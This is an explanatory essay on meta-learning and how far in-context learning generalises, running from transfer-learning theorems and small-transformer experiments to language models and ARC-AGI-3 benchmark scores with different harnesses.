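The exponent can be low even when the tasks look different, provided the source contains evidence about the part of the rule that the target tests. Suppose the rule is "yes" for numbers above ½, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the target and between 0 and 2 in the source. Half of the source's inputs never occur in the target, so transfer should be poor according to older measures of the difference between distributions. But the source has plenty of inputs near ½, so a learner can locate the threshold about as quickly as it would with target data, and ρ = 1. A source with hardly any inputs near ½ would be much less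 useful, although the target's data might still help with the source's task.

One task's data can help a second task more than the second's data helps the first, so a single way of combining the data may not suit every task. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two tasks with the same best classifier, where the first has far more data than the second. Training on all the data together works well for the first task, but on the second it gives an expected error at least 25 percentage points above the best possible. Training on only the second task's data does much better on that task. This is exactly the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise, and it occurs even though the tasks share a best classifier.

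### When more tasks do not help

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, without knowing how useful each source is, no algorithm can guarantee in general that its error will fall as the number of tasks grows. A learner with that knowledge could combine the right sources, and its error would fall. Without it, when there are enough sources and each has a small, fixed number of examples, the best guarantee is no better, up to a constant factor, than the one from the target's own examples alone.

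A simplified version with coins shows the difficulty. Suppose 10,010 coins all favour the same side, but nobody knows which. Ten of them always land on that side, while the other 10,000 favour it so slightly that they are practically fair. After flipping each coin three times, you must predict how one of the ten will land, without knowing which coins they are. About 1,250 of the nearly fair coins will show three heads and about 1,250 will show three tails. The ten reliable coins add 10 to one of these totals, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between the totals by about 50. Betting on the side with the larger total is therefore right only about 58% of the time, even though a single flip of any coin known to be one of the ten would reveal the answer.

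This is consistent with Baxter's guarantee, which is about the average error. A wrong bet produces an error on every flip of the ten good coins but makes almost no difference on the others, so it raises the average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The obvious remedy is more data from each source. A fair coin has only about one chance in 500,000 of landing the same way 20 times in a row, so after 20 flips of each coin the ten good ones would be easy to identify. The 2020 theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the number of examples per source is below 2/β − 1, where β runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the labels are less noisy. For β = 0.1 this means at most 18 examples, and for β = 0.5 at most 2.

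*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) removes this limit by making the good sources noisy too. In one of its examples, a single coin favours the correct side and all the others are fair. Suppose the good coin lands on the correct side 56.8% of the time and you can flip every coin 1,000 times. If you know which coin is good, you will identify the correct side with at least 99% probability, but if you don't, and there are at least 10¹⁶ coins, any method is wrong at least 14% of the time. If you can flip every coin a million times but the good coin's rate is only 50.2%, both figures stay the same.

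This example uses a weaker good coin when the number of flips is larger. For any fixed set of coins, enough flips would reveal the good one. So no number of examples per task is sufficient for every possible set of tasks, though extra examples can still help for a given set. Hanneke and Xu point out that the coin example doesn't fully prove their claim, because even an informed learner has no better worst-case guarantee when labels are this noisy. Their main theorem covers β strictly between 0 and 1, where an informed learner can achieve a better guarantee that an uninformed one cannot match.

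The theorem's construction uses at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) tasks with n examples each. For β = 0.5 this is nⁿ, or 10 billion tasks with 10 examples each and about 10²⁶ tasks with 20. Hanneke and Xu accept that practical problems will rarely involve exponentially many tasks, and all the known negative results of this kind require that many. If the number of tasks is far smaller than the number of examples of each, pooling the data is nearly optimal. Nobody has determined what happens between these extremes.

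A little extra knowledge is enough to restore good results. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner can do nearly as well as a fully informed one if it has a ranking of the sources by their usefulness to the target, even without knowing how useful each one is. The ranking can contain some mistakes, as long as it mostly separates the sources worth including from the rest. For example, a hospital might rank other hospitals by how similar their patients are to its own. Pooling all the data also works if the labels have little noise, or if a fixed share of the sources are close to the target.

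Under both theorems, the learner can still use examples from the target task. In the worst case, the learner has to learn it from scratch because experience with other tasks doesn't help.

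## When small trained models learn beyond their training tasks

Baxter's theorem offers no guarantee for tasks that the training distribution could never produce, but a trained network may still succeed on them. Researchers test this with small networks and artificial tasks so that they know every task a network was trained on and can control how many tasks there are and how much they differ.

### From memorising to learning

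Kirsch and colleagues first trained a network on their scrambled-digit tasks using a single image as input, with no labelled examples. Such a network can get the labels right only by storing something about each task in its weights, and the number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size. They then trained a transformer on sequences of labelled images. A large enough transformer trained on at least 8,192 tasks could also learn tasks with scramblings that were not in its training data.

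To follow this change, the researchers compared a network's accuracy at the start and end of a sequence on training tasks, on new scramblings of the same digits, and on scrambled images from Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Networks trained on few tasks did not improve during a sequence, because they had memorised those tasks and could label their images correctly from the first one. Networks trained on more tasks improved during a sequence, but only on the training tasks, which is task identification. Networks trained on still more tasks improved on all three kinds of task.

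A network trained on digits learned to classify clothing as accurately as one trained on clothing. Transfer from clothing to digits also worked, but less well. The table compares learners trained only on digits with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights after each example. It gives their accuracy on the hundredth image of a new task, after 99 labelled examples. Every task has ten classes, so guessing scores about 10%.

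| | MNIST (digits) | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

The transformer learned each of these collections faster than gradient descent, a general-purpose algorithm, even though it had trained only on digits. But its score of 19.4% on photographs is barely useful. VSML, an earlier system, did better because its designers gave it a form of weight sharing that favours learning over memorising.

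Kirsch and colleagues raised the transformer's score on CIFAR10 to about 45% by first passing the images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformer itself trained only on digits, yet it could still learn a wide range of other collections. Both sides of the dispute can accept that specialised knowledge of photographs and a general learning procedure worked together here.

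The LSTM in the table is an older type of network that stores everything it has learned from a sequence in a fixed-size vector. A transformer keeps information about every earlier example, so its memory grows with the sequence. Kirsch and colleagues varied the size of this memory, or state, in several architectures. Networks with the same state size learned about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights.

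What an in-context learner learns about a task has to fit in its state, so the size of the state limits how complicated a task it can learn. Enlarging the state takes a lot of computation. Ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, but a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so a sequence ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation.

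A varied set of tasks was also not enough by itself. Training often stalled for tens of thousands of steps before the error suddenly fell, and the stall lasted longer when there were more tasks. Some networks trained on very many tasks were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches of tasks shortened the stall, as did using the same assignment of labels for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Even when the researchers biased the training heavily in this way, memorisation gave way to general learning.

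### How many training tasks are enough

Random scrambling makes it hard to say what an ideal learner would do with these images. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a simpler problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear rule, which multiplies the numbers in an input by fixed weights and adds the results. A transformer saw example inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for the next input. The researchers varied the number of rules in training but kept the total number of training sequences the same.

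For this problem, one can calculate the Bayes mixture over the training rules exactly. With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer's error closely matched the mixture's. The transformer performed optimally on those rules but could not learn new ones, because the mixture includes only the training rules.

With many training rules, the transformer departed from the mixture and solved new tasks. In a smaller version of the model, this happened at about 2,900 rules. Beyond that point, its learning curves resembled those of a network trained on unlimited rules, and training four times as long made little difference. Raventós and colleagues called this in-context learning "non-Bayesian" because a learner that performed as well as possible on the training tasks would have stayed with the mixture.

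### Tasks from part of a sphere

The new rules in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training rules. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left whole regions of the task space out of training. Their tasks are also linear rules. Each rule takes a list of ten numbers, x, and outputs y = w·x, the sum of those numbers weighted by the ten entries of w. Every weight vector w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions.

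The researchers chose one direction as the pole and drew training tasks from a cap around it, out to an angle φ. On a globe with the cap centred on the North Pole, φ = 90° gives the northern hemisphere, φ = 120° extends to 30° south, and φ = 180° covers the whole globe. They trained twelve transformers, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each training sequence contained up to 50 examples of a newly drawn task. Each network was trained on about 7.4 million tasks, so the spread of the tasks varied but their number did not. The researchers then tested each network on tasks from bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole.

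Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly outside it. Networks trained on wider caps had low error that was nearly the same at every distance, including in the region opposite the pole. Adding random noise to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°.

A perfect outer loop would not have produced this result. It would have produced the Bayes mixture for the cap, which gives no weight to a vector outside the cap whatever the examples show. For a task outside, the most it can do is settle on the nearest vector inside. If the angle between that vector and the correct one is θ, the average squared error is

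$$\lVert \hat w-w\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

With a 120° cap, the task directly opposite the pole is 60° from the nearest training task. The optimal solution for the training tasks has an error of 1 there, the same as always answering zero. The trained networks did far better, which Goddard and colleagues point out was possible only because they had not matched that optimal solution.

The table includes two calculations alongside the experimental result. The shares come from the geometry of spheres, and the error is what the nearest vector in the cap would give on a task directly opposite the pole.

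| Half-angle of the cap | Share of all tasks in ten dimensions | Share of all tasks in three dimensions | Error of the nearest vector | Trained networks outside the cap (ten dimensions, no noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 3.4 | poor |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | poor |
| 120° | 94% | 75% | 1.0 | near the transition |
| 135° | 99% | 85% | 0.6 | good |

In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of the tasks. The network had to generalize only to the remaining 6%, which makes the result less dramatic than the angle makes it seem. But the share of tasks covered cannot determine the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap leaves out a quarter of the tasks.

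Any task outside a cap of 90° or more is the negative of a task inside it, so a learner could handle the outside task by reversing the sign of every output for the inside one. The networks trained on caps between 90° and 120° did not learn to do this, at least not well enough to predict accurately. A simple relation between old and new tasks therefore does not guarantee transfer, even when the training tasks cover half the space or more.

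In return for their narrower training, the networks trained on narrow caps could start with a good guess for w. With a cap of 15°, a learner can guess the pole itself before seeing any examples, and its average squared error will be at most 0.07. Least squares, the standard method for fitting linear rules, assumes nothing about the direction of w. If it uses the shortest vector that fits the examples, its error starts at 1 and is still about 0.1 after nine examples. Without noise, the tenth example gives it the exact rule.

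Goddard and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. Inside their own caps, the specialised networks beat least squares on short inputs, but the one trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares on long inputs. As with the coin predictors, the specialists' advantage was greatest in the early predictions. The networks above the threshold behaved much like least squares, though their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten examples.

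To vary the number of tasks as well as their spread, the researchers trained 480 more networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of all twelve sizes. Networks trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap learned new tasks inside it but not outside. Success over the whole sphere required many tasks from a wide cap. Baxter's theorem deals with the number of tasks, which determines success inside the cap, but it sets no condition on how wide the cap must be for success outside it.

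The threshold stayed the same when the researchers used networks with two, three or ten layers. A similar transition appeared at about 135° when the output was a yes-or-no label. When tiny neural networks with 12 adjustable numbers computed the rules, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled those numbers. The existence of a transition therefore seems fairly robust, but its position depends on the problem.

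### Fit against complexity

Training pushes a network towards lower error on its training tasks, so it is odd that networks end up with a solution that does slightly worse on those tasks and better on others. To explain this, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that training trades off how well a solution fits the data against how complicated it is.

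One of their three test problems uses urns that contain balls of eight colours in different proportions. In each sequence, the network is given balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. The researchers compare it with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor is given the exact contents of every training urn and infers which one the balls came from. The generalising predictor uses only the distribution that produced all the urns. After n draws that include k red balls, it gives red a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 8), which is Laplace's rule extended from two outcomes to eight.

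The memorising predictor does better on the training urns, since a few draws are enough to recognise a familiar urn and recall its exact proportions. However, it needs a list of all D urns, while the generalising predictor needs only a short formula. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained network as a weighted average of the two. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

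$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)$$

N is the number of training steps so far, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. The memorising predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^−η), so the two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, and the memorising predictor has about 95% when η = 3.

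At the start of training, N is small and the second term dominates, so the simpler, generalising predictor has more weight. As training continues, evidence for the memorising predictor accumulates, and a network that could learn new tasks may lose that ability. Other researchers had already observed this effect, which they call transient generalisation. More training tasks delay it, because a longer list of urns makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. The advantage shrinks because a long enough list looks much like the distribution the urns came from.

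Because evidence grows less than proportionally with training time, the delay grows more than proportionally with the complexity term. If α were 1/2, for example, doubling that term would quadruple the training needed to reach η = 0. If the two predictors came to make nearly the same predictions, the required time could become practically infinite, and the network would stay general.

The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to some of their networks' predictions, then used the fitted formula to predict others. It matched the networks closely across 72 combinations of problem and network settings. For linear rules, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The researchers acknowledge that they chose problems in which two predictors explain nearly all of the behaviour, and that their link between a program's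 length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement is crude. They also fitted the formula only to behaviour on training tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the label "non-Bayesian". The generalising predictor is the Bayes mixture for the wider distribution from which the training tasks came, and if the prior includes a preference for simplicity, choosing this predictor can be the rational response to the training data. By the same reasoning, a network in Goddard and colleagues' study that generalises beyond its cap may have found the best compromise between low loss and a simple rule, even though it has not minimised its loss on the cap.

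The evidence complicates the idea that larger networks are more general. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, only sufficiently large networks learned new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening a network made it memorise more, as if the penalty on complexity had fallen. Both findings can hold if a network needs a certain capacity to learn from examples at all, and extra capacity then makes it easier to store the training tasks. If so, a larger network would need more training tasks to remain general.

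### Two mechanisms

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how these strategies work inside two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network that has learned to generalise can estimate the probability of each next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. A network that has memorised the training chains can instead identify the chain and use its stored probabilities, which requires fewer observations.

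The researchers found a separate circuit for each strategy. The counting circuit is an induction head, a mechanism known from language models. Its first layer attaches a copy of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds earlier positions where the attached copy matches the current state, and reads off which states followed it.

In the memorising circuit, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and a further step uses this average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, to predict the next state. When they replaced the task vector from one chain with that from another, the network predicted according to the second chain's probabilities, although its input still came from the first. Further tests indicated that the vector identifies the task by recording how likely each stored chain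 was, rather than the chain's probabilities themselves.

Which circuit a network ended up with depended on the number of training chains, and there were two thresholds.

| Training chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises the chains and never learns to generalise |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Learns to generalise, then drifts towards memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Learns to generalise and probably stays that way |

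The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head fairly soon or never did. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, raised the threshold tenfold.

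The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so memorising 7,000 chains means storing 630,000 numbers. The induction head works for any chain without storing its probabilities. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a size of about 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

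Nobody can observe directly that a network will never memorise, so the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how much longer memorising takes as chains are added. A second method gave about 5,000. Raventós and colleagues had reported that networks with many training tasks only move closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw even these networks drift slowly back towards memorising. An upper threshold would reconcile the two accounts in principle, but the networks may not have trained for long enough.

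Gibson and colleagues also found that the memorising circuit can generalise. If the task vector has room for at least about 100 numbers, one for each pair of states, and there are enough training chains, it can store the counts themselves. This fits Kirsch and colleagues' finding about state size, since a learner cannot estimate 100 probabilities from a summary too small to hold them. With few training chains, however, even networks with large enough task vectors still identified stored chains.

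### Outside the family of tasks

All the tests so far keep something fixed between training and testing. Goddard and colleagues' tasks are all linear rules, and Gibson and colleagues' are all Markov chains with ten states. Kirsch and colleagues changed the pictures but always asked for one of ten labels, and they acknowledge that their learner cannot yet handle inputs and outputs of arbitrary size.

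In *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni found that transformers did well on new functions from the classes in their training data but failed in various ways on functions from outside those classes. They suggest that the ability is "more closely tied to the coverage" of the training data than to any fundamental capacity to generalise. In the title of a related paper, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), they call this ability narrow model selection, meaning that the network can choose a suitable type of model for the data. This amounts to task identification among whole classes of function.

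Transformers can fail even on linear rules if the test rules are too unlike the training rules. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed when the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. This is as if every training task depended only on the first five numbers in the input and every test task only on the last five. It closely resembles the example of objects that differ in shape, colour and size, where training on shape and colour does not teach a learner to use size. Vectors from a narrow cap, by contrast, vary at least slightly in every direction.

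The inputs can also be unfamiliar while the rules stay the same. Goddard and colleagues report that transformers also failed in this case in earlier research, and they suspect that the training inputs were not varied enough. When they drew the inputs from caps of increasing size, they again saw a transition, at about 105°, but it was less clear.

Experiments with real images give similar results, though with less control over what the network has already learned. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on image collections from nine domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, and tested it on a tenth. Each task had five classes with five labelled examples each. Increasing the training collections from 9 to 18 to 27 improved accuracy in every left-out domain, though only modestly for microscopy,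 manufacturing and printed characters.

They then tested on image collections outside their training data to see whether more classes or more images made the difference. The small training set had 20 classes per collection, the medium one had many more classes with the same number of images per class, and the large one mainly added images. Guessing would score 20%.

| Training set | Birds | Aircraft | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
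|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62% | 29% | 64% | 26% |
| Medium: more classes | 89% | 40% | 78% | 31% |
| Large: more images per class | 90% | 41% | 79% | 32% |

Nearly all the improvement came with the extra classes, which agrees with the experiments on artificial tasks. The medium set also contained more images than the small one, so the comparison does not completely isolate the number of classes. Not all the test images showed new kinds of subjects, since the training domains included animals, vehicles and images taken from above. Accuracy was closest to chance on skin lesions, which had no close counterpart in training. The transformer also received its images through a network already trained on ImageNet, so it did not have to learn visual features from these tasks.

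Defenders of general intelligence can point to networks that succeed on tasks that had zero probability under their training distribution. An engine that has only learned to play chess does nothing comparable. Nothing guaranteed that the networks would succeed, and they did so by departing from the strictly optimal solution for their training tasks. This apparently happened because a rule that works everywhere can be simpler than one that works only on the training tasks. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of regularity when he says that people can cope with the Moon.

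Sceptics can reply that the same experiments show how much preparation this takes. Goddard and colleagues' networks had to train on tasks from most of the sphere before they could handle the rest, and the method they learned resembled least squares, which is a method for linear rules. Networks trained on a narrower range of tasks did better within that range when they had few examples, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect of specialists. No network in these experiments that had trained on one family of problems, such as linear rules, went on to learn a different family.

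## How general in-context learning is in large language models

Kirsch, Goddard and their colleagues chose the family of problems that each of their networks trained on. Large language models train on text that people wrote for many different purposes. If this training is also a kind of meta-learning, its task distribution is far broader than a sphere of linear rules, and it is much harder to say what lies outside it.

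### Predicting text as meta-learning

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. In the meta-training objective, each document D counts as a short task, and the network predicts each token from those before it. The first line of a document may not show whether it is a recipe, a court judgment or a list of capital cities. A network that identifies the kind of document from the text so far will predict the remaining lines better, so the outer loop favours such networks.

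Language models' predictions improve within a document. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that the models' loss was lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. This improvement makes a language model a learning algorithm by Kirsch and colleagues' definition.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 as a meta-learner, with pretraining as the outer loop and "in-context learning" as the inner loop that runs while the network reads a single sequence. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the examples in that sequence or recognises one it saw in training, and they expected the answer to vary by task. Translation must come mostly from pretraining, since a handful of sentences cannot teach a vocabulary. Invented word puzzles seemed more likely to be learned from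 the examples, so Brown and colleagues tested several.

| Puzzle | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random characters inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all letters but the first and last | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Read a word written backwards | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Examples greatly improved GPT-3's performance on the first puzzle. Brown and colleagues thought the puzzles were too artificial to be common in the training text, though they could not rule this out. Examples hardly helped GPT-3 write words backwards, even though that operation is no more complicated than the others, so its ability to use examples did not work equally well on every simple rule.

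Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden "concept", such as the format and subject of a document, governs the text in it. An ideal predictor then averages over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

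This is a Bayes mixture in which each document is a task. Consider the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Suppose one document in a hundred is a list of nationalities, and in the rest a nationality follows "was" only 5% of the time. The probability that the document is such a list rises from 1% to 17% after the first sentence and 80% after the second, so "Polish" becomes a good guess. The model uses the examples only to infer which of the facts it already knows about Curie should come next.

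To test the account, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, even though the prompts, which joined separate examples end to end, looked unlike anything in training. They failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training set. In this setting, in-context learning was task identification, as the theory predicts. But small networks often begin to learn unfamiliar tasks only when they train on thousands of tasks, far more than the five concepts used here.

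### Widening the distribution on purpose

Laboratories no longer rely on text alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the optimiser makes successful attempts more probable. If q is the collection of environments, a an attempt and R the score, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid e)}\big[R_e(a)\big]$$

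where π_θ(a | e) is the probability that the model with weights θ makes attempt a in environment e. This quantity is generality in Majumdar's sense, relative to q. The outer loop shapes how the model explores and reasons, and the inner loop is a long attempt at one task, in which the model can notice its mistakes and change its approach. Unlike the tasks implicit in text, q is something the laboratory chooses.

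The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such collection in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An automated process invented tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under many constraints, and supplied each with data, software tools and a program to verify the answer. With programming and web search tasks included, the collection had more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone improved the model's scores on three tests of tool use, while training only on programming and search did not. This is consistent with the idea that the variety of environments matters, but the three tests also resembled the invented tasks more than programming or search.

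Researchers disagree about how far such training generalizes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, current models can automate a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback about which answers are correct. The foundation infers that the models still depend on task-specific training, which now supplies chains of reasoning as well as facts. It argues that people, by contrast, can reason in fields they know nothing about.

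### Traces of the training text

If a language model is a specialist in predicting text, it should make more errors when a task or its answer is rare in text, even if frequency is irrelevant to solving the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. The model also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

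A preference for probable text helps with prediction but hurts performance on this decoding task. Suppose the encoded letters favour the correct word over another by four to one, but the other word is 20 times as common in that position. A Bayesian predictor would then favour the wrong word by five to one. If more careful decoding raised the evidence to a thousand to one, the predictor would favour the correct word by 50 to one, and the preference would hardly matter.

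In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated their earlier tests on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that writes out many intermediate steps before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning steps on the improbable ones. People also decode a sensible sentence more easily than a jumble, so this effect alone does not distinguish specialists from generalists. It does show that o1's reinforcement learning reduced the influence of the text distribution without removing it.

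These tasks came with instructions. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter instead examined how models learn from examples, varying the prompt's wording, the number of examples and how far the test cases differed from them. He concluded that in-context learning is effective and does count as learning, but has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Models relied on regularities in the prompt and were sensitive to changes in the distribution, particularly when they reasoned step by step.

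### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that the foundation's paper introduces, tests learning from experience more directly. François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that human intelligence is specialised, co-founded the foundation and helped design the benchmark. In earlier versions, the model saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one into the other. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, using at most six keys and selecting cells. Nobody tells it the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

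The designers exclude words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", from the games. A player needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, including the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. The benchmark therefore measures generality over tasks that suit human expectations. This fits Chollet's older view, because a creature without those expectations might find the games very hard.

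Success depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the rule used at the launch in March 2026, by which time people had solved all 135 games:

$$\text{score for a level}=\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right\}$$

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight. The organisers planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the person, so any level it completed would score at least 4%. Reasoning that does not change the game does not lower the score, so the score measures how much experience a model needs rather than how much computation.

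The best score reported at launch was 0.37%, and the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each completed level earns at least 4%, so a score that low means the model failed at nearly everything beyond the occasional opening level.

Scores then rose quickly. The table lists tests on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) separately from tests that used the provider's own way of managing the model's memory.

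| Model and date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March (rescored in April) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

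The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A press release for the winning team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms that the foundation announced its annual results on 4 December. It does not mention the commercial models, so the evidence for their December scores is weaker.

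### What the two figures measure

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same unpublished games through different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories instead of leaving the model to select what to keep. ARC Prize treats the standard-harness score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same interface. The score on the provider's harness indicates how well a model performs with the memory system built for it.

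The 99.9% figure spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the two were comparable. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%.

On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort. On the provider's harness it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra's weights were therefore sufficient for nearly all the games, but on the standard harness it lacked a good enough record of what it had learned in play. Memory was also the limit in Kirsch and colleagues' small networks.

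OpenAI had already made this argument for its previous model, whose reasoning the standard harness discarded after each action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completes all six levels of one game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold gain. The word "tripled" suggests that OpenAI used the public games, on which the model's official score was 13.3%.

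Chollet responded that he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the developer reports them and their cost, but rejects software made for the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, illustrates why. With a handcrafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the intelligence in the first result came from the designers.

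Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan with it, without changing the models' weights. The 99% score is self-reported, covers only the public games, and is based on the better of two attempts whenever the first scored below 80. Even so, it suggests that models released by July could already work out most of these games with a harness to organise their efforts.

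A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finishes every level but takes about 26% more actions than a person, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also mean that the model plays as well as a person on 63% of the material and fails on the rest. ARC Prize found that frontier models come closer to the second pattern. Once a model has understood a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected before the launch that even a successful AI would need much more exploration than people do.

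On the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles. The median is easier to beat than the standard The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players.

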